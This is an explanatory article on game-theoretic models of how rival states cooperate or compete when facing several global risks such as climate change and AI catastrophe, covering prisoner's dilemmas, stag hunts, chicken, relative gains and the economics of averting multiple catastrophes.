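# Game-theoretic models of cooperation and competition between states facing several global risks

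## States, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a general form in 1944, and researchers have since used it to explain why states often fail to reduce a common danger even when all of them would gain from doing so. The simplest models cover one danger at a time, but governments have to deal with several at once. China and the United States together produced about 45% of the world's carbon emissions in 2021, based on figures in CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Modelling the global climate change problem*, and they also lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their actions on either climate change or AI can change which actions are worth taking on the other.

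Suppose two rival states, A and B, both face a warming climate and are both developing AI systems that might one day escape their developers' control. For each risk, a state can make a sacrifice that lowers the risk for both states (restraint) or decline to make it (defection). Restraint might mean closing coal plants early in the case of climate, and slower development and more testing in the case of AI.

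### The parts of a game

The players are two states, A and B. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation that could arise. For example, "cut emissions this year, and keep cutting for as long as B does" is a strategy, while "cut emissions this year" is only its first move. A payoff is a number that represents how highly a player ranks an outcome. If A prefers both states cutting emissions to neither cutting them, the first outcome has the larger payoff for A. In a game played once, with no element of chance, only the order of the payoffs matters. Their sizes also matter when payoffs are added up over many years.

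Here is one possible set of payoffs for the climate problem, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever B does, and by symmetry it is B's as well. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained.

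Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no state can gain by changing only its own choice. Here, a state that switched to restraint alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Payoffs in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma, one of several patterns that a shared danger can produce.

A and B cannot secure mutual restraint just by talking first. If A believes B's promise to restrain itself, A still does best by defecting, and B can see this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls such promises "cheap talk". A court could enforce the bargain within a country, but CORE Econ points out that no world government exists to enforce one between countries, so an agreement will hold only if each state wants to keep it.

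With more than two states, the same logic appears as the problem of public goods. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. A stable climate is a standard example. Free riding means taking the benefit without helping to provide it. CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* gives the example of four farmers and an irrigation system. Contributing costs a farmer $10 and raises the value of the crop on each of the four farms by $8. A farmer who contributes is therefore $2 worse off than if she had kept her money, however many of the others contribute. Each farmer would gain $22 if all four contributed, but if each follows her own interest, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything.

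A player can free ride even when free riding is not its dominant choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes cases in which a person would pay for an important good if few others did, but stops once many do. A large state can be in that position on climate change, because it suffers enough of the damage from its own emissions that some cuts are worthwhile even if no other state makes any.

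Another kind of equilibrium, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes threats that a state would be worse off carrying out. Suppose A announces that it will end all trade with B unless B closes its coal plants, and suppose the embargo would hurt A more than B's emissions do. If B believes the threat, it closes the plants, A never has to act, and neither gains by changing its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if B refused, A would be better off doing nothing. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame-perfect, because the strategies in a subgame-perfect equilibrium must still be a Nash equilibrium when the game is started from any point within it, including points that the players never expect to reach.

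### Repeated play

A and B set emissions and fund laboratories year after year, and each can respond to what the other did before. To compare a gain now with losses later, a model uses a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and a payoff of 10 in two years counts as 8.1. A payoff of R in every period forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1−δ).

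Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use the standard letters for the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma:

- T, the temptation: what a state gets by defecting while the other restrains itself
- R, the reward: what each gets when both restrain themselves
- P, the punishment: what each gets when both defect
- S, the "sucker's payoff": what a state gets by restraining itself alone

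In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S. Now let both states follow a harsh strategy known as Grim: restrain until somebody defects, then defect forever. If B plays this way and A goes on restraining, A's total is R/(1−δ). If A defects today, it gets T once and then P in every later period, which comes to T + δP/(1−δ). A keeps its promise if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T−P) ≥ T−R, and so

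**δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

The numerator is what a state gains in the period when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus R−P, the loss it then suffers in each period of punishment. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, restraint and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, while at 0.4 restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Waiting a few years before cheating does not help A, because it faces the same comparison whenever it cheats.

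The threat is credible because once each state expects the other to defect forever, its best reply is to defect too. The two strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A promise holds only if B can notice a breach and respond quickly enough, because the time this takes is one "period" in this calculation. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 per year has one of about 0.35 per decade, so a promise that holds comfortably when breaches are discovered within a year fails, on the payoffs above, if they stay hidden for ten. The game must also have no known last round. Both states would defect in a known last round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin,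 1986) calls this the classic case in which a fixed horizon destroys cooperation.

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, when the same players meet repeatedly with no fixed end and care enough about the future, they can sustain as an equilibrium any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for subgame-perfect equilibria with discounting. Their proof covers every two-player game, and larger games under a technical condition that makes it possible to reward players who carried out a punishment.

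If A and B are patient enough, they can keep a climate agreement going without a world government to enforce it. Patience doesn't guarantee restraint, though, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game, and so are many lopsided arrangements in which A holds back most of the time and B only now and then.

Laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. In the first round of the seventh game, 49% of people chose restraint where the condition above held, compared with 14% where it did not. The threshold therefore matters a good deal, but about half of those who could have sustained restraint did not try it.

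Part of the explanation is that the formula leaves out S, the payoff from restraining alone, because it assumes A is sure that B is playing Grim. If A thinks B is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, the threshold rises to (T−R+P−S)/(T−S). This is 0.6 with the payoffs above, where S = 0, and would be 0.75 if restraining alone were much worse, say S = −3. In the experiments, restraint was more common where this stricter condition held, but even then the rate in the seventh game was only 56%. A state that expects to be ruined if it alone holds back needs to be far more patient, or far more trusting, than the basic condition implies.

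### The chance that the game ends

These models represent catastrophes with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The idea comes from fields such as reliability engineering, where it describes the failure of equipment. A world that faces a constant hazard rate of 1% a year has about a 37% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe.

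A terminal catastrophe ends all future payoffs for every state. Its hazard rate therefore lowers the discount factor, because states receive the next period's payoffs only if no such catastrophe happens first. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on the economics of extinction risk, starts from the known result that mortality makes a rational planner discount the future even without impatience, and notes that extinction risk leads to the same form of discounting. If β is the weight a state would give the next period out of impatience alone, and h is the chance of a terminal catastrophe before that period, then the discount factor is δ = β(1−h).

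If a period is long enough that β = 0.55 and there is no risk of a terminal catastrophe, δ is also 0.55. This is above the threshold of 0.5 for restraint, so A and B can keep their climate agreement. A 10% chance per period that an AI catastrophe ends everything lowers δ to 0.495, and the agreement is no longer an equilibrium, even though nothing about the climate has changed.

Experimenters cannot make people play forever, so they use much the same method. After each round the game stops with a known probability, and the chance of continuing serves as the discount factor. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that about 20% of people playing their fifteenth game choose restraint in the first round when the chance of another round is 10.5%, compared with about 81% when it is 89.5%.

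The example assumes that A and B cannot affect h. If their restraint on AI lowers h, it also improves their chance of having a future, and the sum has to include that gain.

### When risks interact

The AI hazard in that example undermined a climate promise, which is one way two global risks can interact. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. The crises' joint harm differs from the sum of the harms they would do separately, and usually exceeds it. Lawrence and colleagues identify three causal pathways that can connect the systems: stresses common to several of them, domino effects from one to the next, and feedbacks between them.

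Those pathways describe how harm spreads. In the narrower sense needed for a game, two risks interact when a state's best choice on one depends on how severe the other is, or on what states do about the other. This can happen in at least three ways.

Global risks are linked partly through shared resources and shared survival. Money and diplomatic effort that state A puts into sea walls are not available for testing AI systems, and an emissions cut whose benefits arrive in 2100 is worth less if a terminal catastrophe may come first. A remedy for one risk can also create another. If a state cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, its neighbours might have to worry about the spraying as well as the warming. Risks can be linked even without a physical connection, because the same states deal with each other on several issues. A can make its conduct on AI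 depend on state B's conduct on climate, which is known as issue linkage, and a quarrel over one issue can spoil talks on the other.

### What a model of this kind can show

A game-theoretic model shows what follows from stated preferences. This is enough to establish, for example, that two well-informed governments that wish each other no harm can, surprisingly, end up with an outcome both regret. The model also shows which quantities a result depends on. In the derivation above, these were the gain from cheating, the cost of punishment and the weight on the future, and a negotiator can try to change any of them.

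The payoffs have to come from outside the model. CORE Econ models the climate problem between China and the United States with three different sets of payoffs. With the first, both countries keep polluting. With the second, mutual restraint and mutual pollution are both equilibria. With the third, each country waits for the other to cut its pollution. Choosing the right set requires evidence about what the two governments want and what they would lose by polluting less. Even with the right payoffs, an equilibrium is not a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes equilibrium concepts in economics as "tools for analysis, not predictions of what we expect to observe".

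People also depart from pure self-interest, often for the better. According to CORE Econ, at least about a fifth of players in one-off prisoner's dilemmas cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also documented villages that maintained shared irrigation systems under their own rules. Her findings may not carry over well to the atmosphere, because the communities she studied could keep outsiders from using the resource, which is impossible with states and the air.

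The models also assume that a state is a single rational actor, with one set of preferences and one discount factor. CORE Econ explicitly treats each country "as if it were a single individual". Without this simplification, there would be no two-player game to solve. But A's "choice" on emissions results from elections, ministries and lobbying, and a cabinet that expects to lose office in two years may care much less about 2050 than the country does.

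The assumption also hides a conflict between generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that climate change is a free rider problem among nations, if one thinks of a nation as persisting through time, because every nation ends up worse off than if all had cut emissions. But individuals who are now old and rich pass most of the harm on to the young and to those not yet born, so polluting does not leave them worse off. A model that treats A as one long-lived person leaves out this conflict, and will tend to make restraint look more attractive to A than it does to the people currently running A.

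For AI, the difficulty is more that private companies build the systems, so a government that sincerely chooses restraint may still have to make its own companies comply.

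## Payoff structures that mix cooperation and rivalry

Oye observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that states have produced arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars. All these cases occurred without a world government, so its absence alone cannot explain their different outcomes. The payoffs and the degree of rivalry between the states also vary from case to case.

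### Three games

The table gives A's payoff in three games that researchers use to model shared dangers. B's payoffs mirror A's, and the last column omits equilibria in which states choose at random.

| Game | Both restrain | A restrains alone | A defects alone | Both defect | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Both restrain, or both defect |
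| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Exactly one restrains |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by defecting. A therefore does best by matching B's choice, and has no reason to defect if it trusts B to restrain. CORE Econ models climate change as this kind of game by assuming that the two governments dislike inequality and return good treatment, so neither wants to pollute while the other cuts emissions. Some writers also model AI races as stag hunts, though others dispute the choice.

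In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The payoffs in the table come from Arce and Sandler's *Transnational public goods* (2001). Each state can provide one unit of protection at a cost of 2. The first unit is worth 3 to each state, whoever provides it, and a second unit adds only 1 more. A lone provider therefore nets 1 and its partner 3, while two providers net 2 each. A does better to provide nothing if B provides a unit, and to provide one itself if B does not.

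Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each state restrains itself with probability one half. A quarter of the time neither state provides any protection, and the average payoff is only 1.5. If the two states instead tossed a coin that both could see, and the loser restrained itself, each would average 2 and neither would gain by ignoring the result. Arce and Sandler argue that treaties and alliances could coordinate states in the same way, by providing signals for each state to follow.

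CORE Econ models climate change as a game of chicken when continued pollution by both countries would bring a significant risk of human extinction. A government that could irrevocably commit to polluting would force the other to cut emissions. But both governments know this, and if both commit to polluting, they get the outcome that each ranks last.

A change in cost alone can turn one of these games into another. With Arce and Sandler's benefits held fixed, each state provides protection whatever the other does if a unit costs less than 1. Between 1 and 3, the game is chicken. Between 3 and 4, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone unit costs its provider more than it returns, though both states would still gain if both provided one. Heckathorn (1996) makes a similar point about benefits, that a prisoner's dilemma turns into a game with almost no conflict if the collective good becomes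 valuable enough. Cheaper technology can have the same effect. CORE Econ notes that renewable energy is now the cheapest option in some regions, so restraint there no longer costs more than pollution.

### How separate efforts combine

What a state's effort achieves can also depend on how it combines with everyone else's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for turning individual contributions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ into a shared level of protection X:

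- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in carbon emissions work this way, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from.
- **Weakest effort:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer's example is a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.
- **Best effort:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If one laboratory develops a vaccine that everyone can use, the lesser efforts of other laboratories add nothing.

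Sandler's (2023) list of such rules also includes the threshold, where contributions achieve nothing until they reach a set level. Experimenters have used this rule to represent dangerous climate change.

One danger can involve more than one rule. If an AI system that escaped its developers in any country would endanger every country, safety depends on the least careful developer. But a reliable, published method for controlling such systems could protect everyone, so the outcome of research on control may depend on the best effort.

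To see how the rule changes the game, suppose full protection is worth 4 to each state and restraint lowers a state's payoff by 3. Under the sum rule, each state's restraint supplies half the protection. This gives A the following payoffs.

| Rule | Both restrain | A restrains alone | A defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
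| Best effort | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The sum rule produces a prisoner's dilemma. The weakest-effort rule produces a stag hunt, because a state that defects while the other restrains itself destroys the protection it hoped to get without contributing. The best-effort rule produces something close to chicken, because one state has to make the effort, each would prefer that the other do it, and a second effort is wasted.

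With two states, a threshold is the same as the weakest-effort rule if both must restrain, and the same as the best-effort rule if one is enough. In larger groups, the threshold can fall between these extremes. Suppose that restraint costs a state 3, and that all five states in a group gain 4 if at least three restrain. A state that restrains alone loses 3, so universal defection is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for exactly three states to restrain, since each nets 1 and would get 0 if it stopped. The states must first be confident enough to reach three, as in a stag hunt, and then settle which two get 4 for doing nothing, as in chicken.

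Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models two parties who each choose how much to spend on keeping a computer system running. The same mathematics applies to states choosing how much effort to put into reducing a risk. Suppose A would pay for up to 10 units of protection and B for up to 6. Under the sum rule, where protection depends on combined effort, A provides all 10 units and B provides none, because it already has more than the 6 it would pay for. Under the weakest-effort rule, where protection depends on the smaller effort, neither gains by exceeding the other, so they can settle at any matching level from 0 to 6.

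Letting one state move first helps under the weakest-effort rule, because A can choose 6, knowing that B will match it, and this eliminates the poorer equilibria. Moving first can do harm under the sum rule, because A can commit to providing nothing and leave B to provide 6. A will prefer this if the extra 4 units are not worth the effort of providing all 10 itself.

Varian also found that the number of parties affects protection when effort is harder for some than for others. A larger group is more likely to include a party for whom effort is very easy, which raises protection under the sum rule. It is also more likely to include one for whom effort is very hard, and under the weakest-effort rule that party's low effort sets the level of protection for everyone.

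Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal by less under the weakest-effort rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-effort rule. He thought this could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested his conclusion on people who chose in turn and found strong support for it. But choosing in turn removes the bad equilibria in Varian's model, so the experiments are weaker evidence about states that must act before they can see what others have done.

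The rule alone does not determine which game the states play, either. Arce and Sandler derived their chicken game from a "weaker-link" good, a milder version of the weakest-effort rule in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. In their model, each state can provide up to two units. Both states would receive a payoff of 4 if each provided two, but extra units lose value so quickly that in equilibrium one state provides a single unit and the other provides none.

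### Adding rivalry

So far A has cared only about its own payoff. A simple way to add rivalry is to write A's utility as

**u_A = π_A − κπ_B,**

where π_A and π_B are the two states' own payoffs and κ, the relative-gains weight, is the amount by which A's utility falls for each unit B gains. At κ = 0, A is indifferent to how B does. At κ = 1, A cares only about the gap between them.

In the stag hunt from the first table, each state gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both defect. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

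| Outcome | A's utility | At κ = 0 | At κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 − 4κ | 4 | 2 |
| A defects alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 − 2κ | 2 | 1 |
| A restrains alone | −3κ | 0 | −1.5 |

If B restrains, A also restrains as long as 4 − 4κ ≥ 3, which means κ ≤ 0.25. Defecting would lower A's material payoff by 1 and B's by 4. Once κ exceeds 0.25, A values the harm to B more than the unit it loses, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. At κ = 0.5, the utilities are ordered 3 > 2 > 1 > −1.5, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is now dominant solely because of rivalry, since the material payoffs have not changed.

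In the previous section's notation, the limit is κ = (R−T)/(R−S). It rises as cheating a partner becomes less attractive. If a lone defector got 2 instead of 3, mutual restraint would survive up to κ = 0.5. The chicken game in the first table also becomes a prisoner's dilemma once κ passes one third, because A would then rather go without protection than provide it while B gains 3.

Two rivals in what began as a stag hunt can still sustain mutual restraint if they play repeatedly. With κ = 0.5, the Grim strategy sustains it when their discount factor δ is at least (3−2)/(3−1) = 0.5.

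### When relative gains block cooperation

Political scientists disagreed about how much states think this way. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that a state with nobody to protect it must worry about its relative strength, and will turn down an arrangement that gives its partner more, even if it would gain a lot itself. He wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus k times the partner's lead. After rescaling, this is the formula above with κ = k/(1+k), so the limit of 0.25 corresponds to k = 1/3.

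Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his prose suggests. In an example from Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), state A would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, A's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so A accepts the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints that states face instead of assuming it as a preference. If fighting does little damage, B may use what it gains today to attack A tomorrow, so even a government that cares only about its own welfare has to watch B's gains. When war would do too much damage to be worth starting, that reason largely goes away. On this view, κ stands for how much A expects to lose later for each unit B gains now, and it should fall when attack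 becomes harder. In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Powell had left out other important reasons for states to care about relative gains.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that they matter much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still among more than two competitors. To illustrate the effect of numbers, suppose a deal would give A 1 and B 3, and κ, the weight A puts on rivals' gains, is 0.5. If B is A's only rival, A's utility changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A refuses. If A spreads the same rivalry evenly over five other states, B's gain counts only a fifth as much, so A's utility rises by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and A accepts. If A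 refused, it would also fall behind any other two states that made such a deal.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on them. Shared dangers raise another difficulty. If state A cuts emissions, all five of its rivals benefit at once, so their average gain is as large as a single rival's would be, and in this calculation extra rivals do not weaken A's concern about relative gains. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate, as the United States and China do in AI.

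The dispute also conflated the division of what is at stake in an agreement with the goodwill that the agreement can produce. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses the 1993 border agreement between China and India to distinguish the two. Land that China keeps is land that India does not get, so the division is always relative, while any goodwill that follows is an additional benefit. Protection from a global danger resembles goodwill, since both states can enjoy it in full. But the states must divide the cost of that protection, and concern for relative gains can do more damage there.

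### Rivals who could both be destroyed

Lieshout noted that a state will accept an alliance from which its partner gains far more if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. A terminal catastrophe can have the same effect as such an enemy, because it leaves no winner. In the earlier stag hunt at κ = 0.5, A gets 2 from mutual restraint and 3 from defecting alone. If any defection brings a probability q of a catastrophe that ends both states, and A values that outcome at 0, defecting against a restrained B is worth 3(1−q), which is less than 2 once q exceeds one third. Above that level the game is a stag hunt again, despite the rivalry.

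Zero is too high a payoff for destruction, however, because it implies that A would rather have both states destroyed than restrain alone, which it values at −1.5. If A values destruction at −10, defecting is worth 3(1−q) − 10q, and a risk q of about 8% is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium.

A damaging catastrophe, which destroys some consumption but leaves the states in existence, need not bring rivals together in this way. If a warmer climate reduces A's consumption by 1 unit and B's by 3, then at κ = 0.5, A's utility rises by 0.5 (−1 + 0.5 × 3).

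### Choosing between equilibria

A stag hunt has a good Nash equilibrium and a bad one, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not rank them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare them. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more from it than from the other. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant here because it gives each player 4 instead of 2. Risk dominance concerns what a player should do when it is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action.

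Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint, with κ set back to 0. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and defection gives 3p + 2(1−p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p exceeds two thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to restrain or defect, A should defect, which makes mutual defection risk-dominant. A loses 2 by restraining when B defects, but only 1 by defecting when B restrains.

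Even mild rivalry makes this worse. With the relative-gains weight included, the required confidence is

**p ≥ (2 + κ)/(3 − 3κ).**

The trust required for mutual restraint is about 67% at κ = 0, 78% at κ = 0.1 and 92% at κ = 0.2. It reaches 100% at κ = 0.25, where mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium. The payoffs can therefore still form a stag hunt when restraint requires more trust than the two states are likely to have.

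Under the weakest-effort rule, the more partners a state has, the more confident it must be that each one will cooperate. Suppose A has ten partners instead of one, and a defection by any of them has the same effect on A as B's defection had. If the partners choose independently, A must be about 96% sure that each will cooperate to be two-thirds sure that all ten will.

Beliefs of this kind can be self-fulfilling. Heckathorn cites research on trade unions in which members who expected few others to take part stayed away too, which lowered participation. CORE Econ describes the same problem in climate policy. If each country expects the other to keep polluting because it always has, both may keep polluting even though each would prefer that they both cut emissions.

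Talking is of limited help because B would promise restraint whatever it intended to do. A's restraint raises B's payoff from 0 to 4 if B also restrains, and from 2 to 3 if B defects, so B wants A to restrain in either case. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust works better. If a lone restrainer got 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because inspectors would expose a cheat within weeks, A would need to be only one-third confident that B would restrain, and mutual restraint would become risk-dominant.

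A may also be unsure what B wants. B will return restraint if its κ is below 0.25 and exploit it if κ is higher. A could find out by restraining first, where B can see it. A then gets 4 if B reciprocates and 0 if B does not, compared with 2 if A defects and B follows. Moving first, A needs to be just over 50% confident that B's κ is below 0.25, instead of 67% when both must choose at once.

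## How one risk changes the incentive to reduce another

The games so far each contain a single risk. When a state faces two, its incentive to reduce one depends on the likely effects of the other. If a drought is likely to leave state A poorer, A has more reason to prevent a flood, because it would be less able to bear the loss. But if an AI catastrophe may leave nobody alive by 2060, A has less reason to pay for flood defences that it would need in 2070.

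### Damaging catastrophes

Governments usually judge a protective project by whether its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this test can give the wrong answer when a society faces several large catastrophes, even if they are physically unrelated. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of present and future consumption it would give up to avert that catastrophe.

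Their simplest example has two dates. Without catastrophes, society would consume 1 unit at each date. Two catastrophes, say a flood and a drought, will certainly strike at the later date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, leaving 0.5 units after one and 0.25 after both. Averting a catastrophe takes a share of consumption at both dates.

Consuming C units at either date has a value of −1/C, and welfare is the sum of the values at the two dates. The values are negative but move closer to zero as consumption rises. A given loss of consumption lowers welfare more when society is poorer. A fall from 1 unit to 0.5 lowers the value by 1, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by 2.

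To find the willingness to pay, w, compare welfare after the sacrifice with welfare if society does nothing:

- **The flood is the only threat.** Doing nothing gives −(1 + 2) = −3. Averting the flood gives −2/(1−w). The two are equal at w = 0.33.
- **Both threaten, and society averts only the flood.** Doing nothing gives −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting the flood gives −3/(1−w), and the two are equal at w = 0.40.
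- **Both threaten, and society averts both.** Doing nothing again gives −5. Averting both gives −2/(1−w), and the two are equal at w = 0.60.

The drought raises society's willingness to pay for flood protection from 33% to 40% of its consumption, because a society made poorer by drought would suffer more from a flood. But society would pay only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because any further sacrifice hurts more once it has given up 40%.

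Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 0.35 of consumption. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither and −3/0.65 = −4.62 if it averts one. If it averts both, it keeps 0.65 × 0.65 of its consumption, and its welfare is −4.73. Each project passes the usual test on its own, since society would give up 0.40 of its consumption to avert either catastrophe, yet society does best by choosing only one. After paying for flood protection, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the drought, slightly less than the 0.35 required.

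The full model covers an endless future. Catastrophes of each kind arrive at random, and each one permanently removes a random share of consumption. The parameter η, called relative risk aversion, measures how much more losses hurt as people get poorer. The formula −1/C corresponds to η = 2. If wᵢ is the willingness to pay to avert catastrophe i, and τᵢ is the cost as a permanent tax on consumption, then the benefit and cost in terms of utility are

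Bᵢ = (1−wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1−τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that gives the largest value of

**(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).**

Because the benefits of averting catastrophes add while the costs multiply, a society that is already averting catastrophe 1 should also avert catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, where B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost. The larger the benefit of averting the first, the harder it is to justify averting the second.

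Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list doesn't reliably find the best set of projects. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η = 2, averting a large catastrophe costs a third of society's consumption, and society would pay up to half. Averting either of two smaller ones costs a fifth, and society would pay up to three eighths. The formula gives 1.33 for averting only the large one, which is better than averting either small one alone, and 1.37 for averting all three. But it gives 1.41 for averting just the two small ones.

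Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven catastrophes. In their results, costs and willingness to pay are percentages of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 15.9 | Yes | 30.9 | Yes |
| Climate | 4 | 4.8 | No | 18.0 | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6 | Yes | 14.1 | Yes |
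| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7 | Yes | 7.9 | No |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1 | Yes | 9.6 | Yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1 | Yes | 8.2 | No |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1 | No | 2.0 | No |

All seven projects pass the usual test at both levels of risk aversion, but the rule does not recommend all seven at either level. Climate is added to the recommended projects at η = 4 because greater risk aversion gives severe losses more weight, and the model treats a climate catastrophe as rare but severe, with a 0.4% chance each year and an average loss of 20% of consumption.

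Martin and Pindyck stress that these inputs are rough. They assumed that averting a climate catastrophe would cost twice as much as complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. If the cost were 2% of consumption instead of 4%, averting it would be optimal under the rule even at η = 2. The table is better evidence that the projects depend on each other than that any particular one should be dropped. The result also depends on how costs enter the model. A referee pointed out that the usual test works if both the catastrophes and the cost of averting them affect the growth rate of consumption and not its level, although Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to model costs.

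In their model, a single society makes all the decisions and pays for every project, whereas rival states decide and pay separately. Suppose the flood and the drought would each strike both A and B. Only A can avert the flood and only B can avert the drought, and averting either one costs the state that does it 0.35 of its consumption. A's welfare is then as follows.

| Both restrain | A restrains alone | A defects alone | Both defect |
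|---|---|---|---|
| −3.08 | −4.62 | −3 | −5 |

When averting a danger costs between 0.33 and 0.40, the two states are in a game of chicken. If B averts the drought, A faces only a flood, and averting it is worth at most 0.33 to A, so A does nothing. If B does nothing, averting the flood is worth up to 0.40 to A, so A averts it. Each state therefore wants the other to act first. At a cost below 0.33, each state would act whatever the other did, and between 0.40 and 0.60 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

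### Terminal catastrophes

The result reverses when either catastrophe alone would destroy the world. Suppose A controls risk 1 and B controls risk 2, and the risks are independent. The world has a 0.5 chance of surviving each risk if the state controlling it does nothing, and 0.9 if that state restrains itself. Restraint lowers that state's payoff by 28, and surviving both risks is worth 100 to each state.

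If both restrain, the world survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each state gets 81 − 28 = 53. If neither does, the probability is 0.25 and each gets 25. If only one restrains, the probability is 0.45. The state that restrains gets 45 − 28 = 17, and the other gets 45.

A does better to match B's choice, since it gets 53 from restraining and 45 from defecting if B restrains, but 17 and 25 if B defects. The game is therefore a stag hunt, even though each state could reduce its own risk without help. If risk 2 did not exist, A would gain 40 in expected payoff from restraint and give up 28, so it would restrain whatever B did. Risk 2 reduces that gain to 36 if B restrains and to 20 if B defects.

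A must therefore be at least 50% confident that B will restrain. Rivalry can also break the equilibrium. A's restraint gains 8 for A and 36 for B, so with the relative-gains weight κ from the previous section, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium only up to κ = 8/36, or about 0.22.

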